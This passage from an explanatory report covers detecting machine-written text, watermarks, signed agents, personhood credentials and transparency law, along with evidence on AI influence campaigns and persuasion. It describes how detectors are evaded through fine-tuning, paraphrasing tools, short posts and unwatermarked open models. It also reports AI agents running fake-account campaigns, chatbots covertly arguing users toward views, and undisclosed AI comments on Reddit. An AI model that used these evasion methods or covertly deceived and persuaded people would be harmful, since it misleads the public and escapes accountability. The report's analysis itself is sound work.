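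If the scores followed bell curves and the posts were independent, 20 posts should have given more than 0.99. The measured figure corresponds to about ten independent posts, which suggests that posts from one account partly repeat the same evidence. The benchmark is also fairly easy, because its bots had revealed themselves, for example by posting text that exposed the model behind them, and because they predate today's better models. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on it may perform poorly on more advanced bots.

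### How text detectors work

To build a trained classifier, developers collect human and machine texts and usually start from a small language model that already represents how words are used in context. They then adjust the model until it reliably labels texts correctly. Such a classifier can pick up combinations of clues that nobody thought to list, but it also learns patterns specific to the models and kinds of text in its training data. One classifier that Trokhymovych and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.999 on texts like those it was trained on and 0.62 on single posts from Fox8-23.

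Other detectors run a text through a language model to measure how unlikely its words are. A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually choosing a likely one, whereas people choose unlikely words more often.

DetectGPT, a well-known detection method, makes small changes to a text and compares the probabilities of the versions. Machine text tends to be near a peak in probability, so most changes make it less probable, while human text shows this pattern less clearly. Binoculars compares the predictions of two openly available models, so it doesn't need the model that wrote the text.

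Probability tests need few or no labelled examples, so they are easier to apply to new kinds of text. But they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, and a short post gives them few words to measure. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' tests on single messages, three detectors that needed no training had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.68, while their own trained classifier reached 0.97 on the same messages. The classifier also did better on longer messages, with its AUROC rising from 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters to 0.99 for those above 150.

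A newer method is to ask a strong general model who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested 72 models this way on texts such as essays, news and fiction. Accuracy at telling human prose from AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (released in 2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026).

Developers can also identify text from their own models by adding a watermark or searching a store of past outputs for a match, although storing users' conversations raises privacy concerns.

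### When the attacker's model is unknown

Most detection experiments give the defender an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers know which model wrote the text. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) measured how well detection works without that knowledge. They generated 505,159 posts on 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, using two GPT-4o models and two Llama models, both as released and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, used up to 2,000 real tweets and cost at most $26 per model. The table shows how often different detectors were right about GPT-4o's posts when humans had written half of all posts.

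| Detector | GPT-4o as released | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, without such training | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

GPTZero flagged the fine-tuned model's posts about as often as it flagged real people's, so its verdicts did not help tell the two apart. The other ready-made detectors did little better, reaching at most 61% accuracy on any fine-tuned model. Human readers did not make up for the detectors' poor performance.

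Fine-tuning did not erase the difference between human and machine posts. The 71.6% accuracy in the first row implies a distance of at least 0.43 between them. Much of the collapse therefore happens because the defender does not know what to look for.

Dawkins and colleagues also tested detectors that had access only to models related to the target. A classifier trained on the released GPT-4o's posts was right only 50.5% of the time about the fine-tuned version. Training it on a closely related version, fine-tuned on fewer tweets, raised this to 69.4%, which is most of what was achievable. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their methods cannot detect a private fine-tuned model, even with access to closely related ones. The classifier results for GPT-4o are better than that conclusion suggests, but the related version shared the target's training data and prompts, and a real defender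 would seldom have anything so similar. Probability tests remained close to guessing for fine-tuned GPT-4o, whichever related model they used.

These results seem to contradict Pagan and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning had mixed effects and sometimes made replies easier to detect, but the two studies made different comparisons. Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned models whose prompts already contained examples of the user's writing, so there was less room to improve. Dawkins and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a prompt that gave only a topic and a stance. They also used only models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the kind that fine-tuning helped most in Pagan and colleagues' tests.

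All these accuracies are for single posts. A detector that is about 70% accurate per post could become quite reliable over a long account history, but more posts would not help one that is 50% accurate.

### Long texts and rewritten texts

Commercial detectors look far better on long, unedited text. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1, a trained detector, on 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human-written, and it flagged none. It detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also detected 97% and flagged one human document. Documents in the full collection averaged 751 words, far longer than a typical social media post. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector.

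Finding no false positives in 9,687 documents is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.03%. Even at that rate, about 97% of flags would be right in a collection where 1% of texts were fully AI-generated, so the base-rate problem largely disappears for this kind of text.

GPTZero does similarly well on unedited human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays, mostly 250 to 500 words long. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled as AI-written with high confidence.

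Rewriting machine text changes how often detectors flag it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts from 2013–15 and 2023–25. They had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, then ran the machine versions through a "humanizer", a commercial program that rewrites text to evade detectors. The table shows the share of texts that Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged. A range means the figures differed between the two periods.

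| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Published abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Published abstracts after AI polishing | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstracts written by AI from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 2–3% | 4% |

An author who has a model polish an abstract is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who has a model write the whole text and then disguises it. Whether a flag on polished text is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. The ideas came from a person, but many of the words came from a model. The prompt also asked for better prose that sounded more human, not just a grammar check.

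The humanizer result comes from a single program, tested against an older version of Pangram than the one Desai and colleagues used. A detector's developer can train a new version on rewritten text, and the humanizer's developer can then respond. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

The weakness has been known since at least 2023, when Sadasivan and colleagues had a model paraphrase machine text several times. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, which means it usually scored the machine text as more human than the human text. At a false positive rate of 1%, a trained detector from OpenAI caught all of the machine texts before paraphrasing and 60% afterward. Human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar and quality, and 70% high marks for preserving the content.

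The near-zero error rates therefore apply to people who submit long texts and don't try to hide the machine's part in writing them. The operator of a deceptive persona can keep its posts short and rewrite them, and paraphrasing a short post loses little of its meaning.

### False accusations

A low false positive rate protects most writers from being wrongly flagged, but not all of them. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles and found AI use in about 9% of them, or some 17,000. Pangram's developer reports a false positive rate of 0.001% for news, while an independent evaluation by Jabarian and Imas found 0.08%. At the first rate, the detector would wrongly flag about two of the articles, and at the second, up to about 150. Neither number would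 change the industry-wide estimate much, but the difference matters to individual journalists, and Russell and colleagues state that their results are not accusations against anyone.

A second detector does not fully settle doubtful cases. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI-generated. The detectors agreed on 98.4% of the human-labelled articles but only 78.4% of the AI-labelled ones. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how each detector treats text that mixes human and AI writing.

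A detector's mistakes on recent writing are also hard to identify. In Karr and colleagues' sample from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts. Abstracts with longer and more academic words tended to score higher, so theologians may face more false accusations because of their field's writing style. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013–15. Undisclosed AI use therefore probably explains many of the recent flags, though nobody knows which ones.

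Earlier research raised a similar concern, that some detectors wrongly flagged people writing in a second language more often. In the essays from before ChatGPT, Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is reassuring about GPTZero on admissions essays, but it does not show that the same holds for other detectors or for short informal posts.

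Refusing to use detectors does not prevent false accusations, because people form suspicions anyway. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge whether essays were AI-written, using a sample that was half human and half AI according to GPTZero. The staff's AUROC was 0.70. Of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero classified about a third as human. Staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and GPTZero's classification. An applicant could therefore lose marks over a wrong guess without being accused.

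In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Many people mocked Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, for asking Claude whether AI had written it. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months too early in asking Claude, since the newest models match specialised detectors at identifying AI text.

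On social media, texts are shorter and detectors less accurate than in any of these cases. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms should not use their models to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any penalty. Karr and colleagues recommend that reviewers of academic work look beyond a score to drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation, but someone who typed a 20-word reply on a phone has no drafts to show.

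## The view that proof of origin should replace detection

Supporters of the third view expect judging authorship by style to fail, because an operator can keep narrowing the differences that a detector measures while innocent writers face accusations. They would rather have machines carry a mark, or people carry proof that they are human, than ask a writer for drafts.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), who drafted the European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, partly agree. They judged that forensic detection, which looks for traces in unmarked content, was not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. Signatories must mark their output and may offer forensic detection as an extra.

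### Watermarks in text

A watermark deliberately adds a difference between human and machine text, so it can remain detectable even if a model's style becomes indistinguishable from a person's. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed the best-known scheme. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the scheme is easier to follow if you imagine that every token is a word.

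Before the model chooses a word, the software feeds the previous word into a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same random-looking output. It uses the result to split the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. It then raises the scores of the favoured words a little and lets the model choose as usual. The split changes with the previous word, so readers don't see the same few words everywhere. Anyone who knows the hash function can later reconstruct each split from the text alone, without access to the model, and count the favoured words. The test is

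z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of words, g is the number of favoured words among them, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step. Someone who knows nothing about the splits will use about γT favoured words. The lower part of the formula is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how far a text lies above the human average.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text has 200 words. A person would use about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so a text with 130 has a z of 4.2. *I Know You Did Not Write That!* (2023) uses a threshold of 4, following Kirchenbauer and colleagues, while *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) uses a stricter 6. By the formula, only about one human text in 30,000 would reach 4. If 1% of 10,000 accounts were machines and the test caught half of them, about 99% of its flags would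 be correct.

This test misses short posts. A post with 20 favoured words out of 30 has a slightly higher share of them than the longer text, but its z is only 1.8. About one human post in 20 would contain at least as many favoured words. *Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that z grows with the square root of the length while the threshold stays the same. The table shows what a text needs to reach a z of 4 when γ is 0.5.

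| Words in the text | Favoured words expected from a person | Favoured words needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | impossible | – |
| 30 | 15 | 26 | 87% |
| 200 | 100 | 129 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 564 | 56% |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues report detecting a watermark from as few as 25 tokens. With half the vocabulary favoured, at least 23 of the 25 would have to be favoured words, so the watermark would have to raise those words' scores strongly. A typical watermark adds 2 to a favoured word's score, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If two words were equally likely, the favoured one now has an 88% chance. But if the model was 99.9% sure of a word outside the favoured list, the alternatives still have less than a 1% chance combined. Set phrases and quotations therefore carry little of the watermark, and raising the scores further makes the model choose words that fit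 less well.

Pooling helps here too, if an investigator knows which posts belong together. Seven posts, each with 20 favoured words out of 30, have a combined z of 4.8.

The false alarm rate can be higher than the formula predicts because real texts repeat phrases, so their words are not independent draws. *I Know You Did Not Write That!* reports average z-scores above 10 for most watermarked texts and near 0 for others, but the original scheme occasionally flagged human writing. Rewriting causes the opposite error, missed watermarks, though Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that removing a watermark requires changing a significant fraction of the text. If a rewrite removed half of the surplus in the 200-word example, leaving 115 favoured words, z would fall to 2.1.

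### Which text carries a watermark in 2026

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, using a related method called SynthID. The EU's code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, now requires the same of every signatory that provides a text generator. The requirement covers free-form text of more than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and exempts very short text. A persona that posts 30 words at a time can therefore use a compliant model and leave no watermark.

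The code's drafters expect watermarks to be less reliable in shorter text than in very long text, even above 200 tokens. Companies may therefore restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, such as researchers, fact-checkers and authorities, until better methods exist. An ordinary reader who suspects that a stranger's text is machine-written may have no way to check it for a watermark. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, but the code also covers organisations that only use AI, so the count does not show how many models watermark their text.

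Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more basic obstacle. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that watermarking requires access to the model's word probabilities at every step. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls this process and can leave the watermark out. *WaterJudge* (2024) suggests that models with the same vocabulary could share one watermarking convention, so one test would cover them all. That would help with developers who cooperate, but people running their own copies could still omit the watermark.

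EU law has a corresponding gap. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an open-source licence does not exempt a finished AI system from marking, but a developer who releases only a model has no duty to mark its output. That duty falls instead on a company that builds a system from the model for its own use. Someone who builds deceptive bots on a downloaded model would therefore be the one responsible for watermarking their output.

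### Agents that sign their requests

Watermarks don't help a website identify who is clicking, and the Commission's guidelines don't require marks on web requests or browser actions. Websites have traditionally relied on a line of text that identifies the visitor's software, but any program can copy another's line. Web Bot Auth, an emerging mechanism, replaces this with a cryptographic signature.

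The agent's developer creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to sign part of the request, typically including the website's address and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, and one copied from another site or an old request fails the check. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that bot detection companies have started to support the mechanism.

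A site can learn very little from a missing signature. If 1,000 of its 10,000 visitors are agents and 800 of those agents sign, the unsigned visitors are 9,000 people and 200 agents, so an unsigned visitor is still a person about 98% of the time. A site that refused everyone without a signature would turn away every human customer. The 200 unsigned agents may include harmless ones whose developers have not adopted the mechanism, as well as any whose operators have something to hide. Wang and colleagues therefore call self-identification an unreliable basis for control, and a website that wants to find undeclared agents has to look at visitors' behaviour.

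Signatures are more useful for giving honest agents access. A ticket shop can recognise an agent by its signature, admit it and limit how much it buys. But the signature identifies the company that holds the key, not which of its customers is using the agent, and there may be thousands of them. The Commission expects an agent that deals with people to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission also suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets, apps that store official proofs on a phone, could hold evidence of an agent's identity and authority.

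### Credentials for people

The other approach is to certify people and leave machines unmarked. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and other institutions, proposed this in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A later design study with the same main title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes three parties: a user, an issuer and the online services that accept the credential.

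The issuer must first confirm that the applicant is a person who does not already have one of its credentials. It can check official documents or compare a scan of the applicant's irises with earlier scans. The applicant's device then creates a secret number, which the issuer signs without seeing it.

When the user joins a platform, the device calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the platform's name. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the pseudonym comes from a validly signed secret but reveals nothing else, including which secret it is. A credential always gives the same pseudonym on a given platform, so the platform can refuse a second account. The pseudonym is different on another platform, and nobody can match the two, even if the platforms and the issuer compare records.

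World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known attempt to do this on a large scale. It scans irises with a device called the Orb and had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. That year, the dating company Match Group announced a trial with Tinder users in Japan. Governments are building a broader system in the EU, where member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallets are mainly for proving facts such as a name or age, but they could also support an anonymous proof of personhood.

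People can lend or sell a credential, and thieves can steal one. An issuer can make this harder by having credentials expire or requiring a face or fingerprint check at each use. Limiting each credential to one account per platform also makes a campaign harder, because someone who wants 10,000 accounts needs 10,000 credentials and cannot reuse a credential to replace a banned account. This would seriously hinder a small company like IntelEye. An organised market could still supply the 10,000 accounts if one in 5,000 of 50 million credential holders sold theirs.

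A certified person can also let an agent write everything. Supporters can accept this, since the credential is meant to limit how many voices one operator controls. That limit is enough for an online petition, where the harm comes from counting one person many times, but it does not help a survey company that wants the respondent's own opinions.

Requiring official documents would exclude many people, since the World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million have no official proof of identity. Issuers could accept other evidence, such as an iris scan, but people would have to visit a scanner and provide biometric data that they cannot change if it leaks. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting such data in the country. Platforms could make the credential optional and restrict only some functions for accounts without one, but those accounts would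 then attract suspicion.

Goldberg and colleagues describe the underlying problem as balancing privacy, free speech and authenticity. The cryptography can in principle protect a dissident's anonymity better than handing a passport to every platform. But it does not hide the dissident's internet address or writing style, and a government can insist on a weaker design. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the EU wallet's technical plans would not provide the unlinkability that EU law called for.

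The last objection is that an issuer can deny someone a credential or invent people. A state that issues credentials could create 10,000 nonexistent citizens for an influence operation, and the privacy protections would make them hard to find. Competition among several issuers reduces this power, because users can go elsewhere and platforms can reject an issuer they distrust. But if a platform accepts five issuers that do not compare applicants, one person can get a credential from each and use all five there. Outside audits of how many credentials each issuer has granted would catch a large fraud more easily than a small one.

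### Duties in force in December 2026

The main EU duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which distinguishes providers from deployers. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and offer or use them under their own name, while deployers use them professionally.

| Rule | Who must comply | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| EU: tell people that they are interacting with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
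| EU: mark AI output and make it detectable | Providers of new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: the same duty for older systems | Providers of systems on the market before August | 2 December 2026 |
| EU: label deepfakes and some texts of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| California: no hidden bots to sell goods or influence votes | Anyone using such a bot | 1 July 2019 |
| California: disclose companion chatbots that could pass for human | Operators of companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 |
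| California: mark AI images, video and audio | Providers with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later date for older systems by giving their providers four extra months. The duty to make watermark detectors work across companies has also been postponed and starts on 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) sets out fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that break the transparency rules.

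The duty to inform people is the one most directly aimed at simulated personas. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, apply it to AI bots on social networks and agents that write to people. An invisible watermark does not satisfy the duty, because people must receive a clear notice by the first interaction. Researchers are exempt if they run a system solely to test whether people can distinguish it from a human, as are police with legal authority to use an undercover AI agent. The duty does not apply when a person properly reviews a model's draft and sends it as their own message. A campaign with enough staff to review drafts could therefore use models for most of its writing without having to disclose this under the rule.

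Labelling rules are stricter for faces and voices than for text. The Commission counts a realistic video of an invented person as a deepfake, so an advertiser that uses an artificial influencer has to label the videos. Written text needs a visible label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and even that text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label what they make. Article 50 doesn't require labels from platforms that only distribute other people's content either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks.

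California's rules leave different gaps. Its AI Transparency Act does not cover text, and until January 2027 large platforms do not have to show users the origin data attached to content. The older bot law applies to text, but only where someone intends to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, automated. An account that a person runs for half the day falls outside that definition, even if a model writes all its other posts.

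## The view that conduct and effects matter more than who wrote the words

A law that depends on how much of an account is automated requires someone to find out who or what wrote its posts. Supporters of the fourth view would rather avoid that question. They want platforms to act when an operator lies about who is speaking, presents accounts it controls as independent, or commits fraud or harassment.

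A campaign from China shows the appeal of focusing on conduct and effects. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators probably worked at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and had ChatGPT write posts that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Apparently fake accounts on X published these posts with links to genuine news stories. The deception lay in the false identities and hidden coordination. Many real Americans have the same complaint, so a fact-checker might have found little to correct, and a text detector would also have flagged citizens who used ChatGPT to express their own opinion.

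The same reasoning applies to fraud, where a victim loses the same amount of money whether software or a person sent the messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which an automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and human staff using ChatGPT handled later stages.

Critics can reply that AI may do more than replace human writers in familiar kinds of campaign. If one operator can run thousands of convincing personas, readers may be unable to judge what other people think, even if no single post is harmful.

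### Synthetic consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make this case in the journal Science. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps lasting identities and memories,
- coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone and content,
- adapts in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- needs little human oversight, and
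- can operate across several platforms.

Employees of the Russian Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues compare this operation with one run by AI agents, which they argue could remove the limits on cost and speed that hold back an operation run by people.

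The danger they stress most is synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. People reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose people are right about some question 60% of the time and a reader starts undecided. Each independent opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5, so five people who agree should make the reader about 88% confident. If one operator runs all five accounts, they count as one opinion at most, and the reader should be no more than 60% confident.

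A swarm could exploit this by placing personas in separate communities, where each adopts the local language and expresses the same view. The personas can also like posts that support it. A reader then sees agreement among groups that usually disagree, moves towards the apparent majority, and may repeat the view to others. This can work even if no single post is false or especially persuasive.

Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they expect. They list as documented both fabricated news outlets and deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. In January 2026, they were still forecasting the use of thousands of personas that coordinate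 in real time and run millions of small experiments on their audience. They also forecast harms to democracy, but call these "conditional claims" because the outcome depends on how platforms, media and politicians respond.

Part of the forecast has since come true. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) had already reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, September 2026) then reported that hundreds of AI agents had opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false posts. American officials said the agents had handled every stage, including coordination, with minimal human involvement. The campaigns were still crude. These reports show that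 operators can automate a campaign from start to finish, but not that readers mistook the fake accounts' views for majority opinion.

### Reach

A message can influence only those who see it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates receiving a message from accepting it. A language model makes messages cheaper to produce, but it doesn't get people to see them.

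OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six different X accounts posted six of them. One tweet received over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship.

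This is plausible, but one batch of tweets is weak evidence. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, yet its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, so something else must have contributed, such as the wording or X's recommendations. The batch shows that AI text doesn't guarantee an audience, but it included no tweets by human writers, so it can't show whether the same accounts would have done better or worse with human authors.

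Other campaigns also drew little visible engagement. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement described an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The YouTube videos OpenAI found from its campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, had at most four views each. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most posts from the data centre campaign and a related one about tariffs. It put both in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

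Operators did better when they used an audience that someone else had built. One user, probably in Russia, had almost no success on Facebook but placed articles on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who apparently does not exist. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and rated the operation in the fourth category, which covers campaigns that reach mainstream media.

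These reports cover only campaigns that OpenAI discovered, and it can see little of what operators do with downloaded models. OpenAI also sells the models and depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees both. But other observers also distinguish output from influence. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues by contrast that AI can improve the quality of foreign campaigns as well as increase their quantity, but that it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion.

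Public opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread between 2023 and 2025. One story was that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could track the story by counting posts on X that contained both words. They told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that each story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the following week.

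That is a large effect on what people discussed, though keyword counts also include posts that mock or correct a story. The stories were also well documented, so they may have spread more widely than typical ones. More importantly, Storm-1516 relied on influencers with existing audiences, and real people then repeated the stories. A platform that looked only for machine-written text could have missed most of this activity, which supports the case for policing conduct.

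AI tools can bring false claims to a wide audience. Shortly before the November 2026 elections, a fake video linked to Russia falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An operator who gets a false claim into a chatbot's answers doesn't need followers, and removing fake accounts would not correct those answers.

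### Persuasion

AI is very persuasive once someone is paying attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those after a non-political chat. Many of the human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

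| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

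The AI's advantage in the debates came mostly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

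Long, instant replies would make many people suspicious of a simulated persona, and participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like. An operator whose persona must pass for a person in live chat would therefore have to give up much of the AI's advantage, though a persona as persuasive as a coached debating champion would still be formidable. Disclosure may weaken persuasion less than one might hope. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

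The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

In ordinary use, AI may persuade far less. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while the other two used an unmodified chatbot. The third group then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

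Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate. A one-point effect could still decide a close election if most voters were exposed, but only the provider of a very popular chatbot could arrange that exposure. The experiment also tested one assistant that people had chosen to use, rather than a group of personas that seem to be fellow citizens.

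For misinformation to spread, people must pass it on as well as believe it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Arguing against a conspiracy also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguing for one had little.

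Several commentators also distinguish persuasion in experiments from influence in the real world. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) expects real influence to be harder to achieve than experimental success. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) broadly agrees but warns that AI's persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to measure. The absence of evidence is therefore only modestly reassuring, particularly for covert campaigns, where nobody knows who was exposed.

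### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

The best-known attempt to measure covert persuasion in a real community took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used semi-automated accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without disclosing that AI had written the comments.

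*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes three versions. A generic version received only the post. A personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their earlier posts. The third version used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, software generated 16 drafts and a model chose the best. A researcher then checked the chosen draft for harmful content.

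The personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the fine-tuned model's 9%, compared with 3% for people's direct replies. Personal data therefore added little or nothing. The researchers also report that no users raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The comparison with people is weaker than it appears from these figures. The researchers randomly chose which version of the AI replied to a post, but the human comments were not randomly assigned. They also compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever people happened to write. However, the generic and personalised versions also did better than at least 96% of the forum's most successful users, so weak human replies don't fully explain the gap. The researchers also discarded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. If posters who had changed their minds were more or less likely to delete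 their posts, the rates would be biased. And people who ask strangers to change their minds may be unusually open to persuasion.

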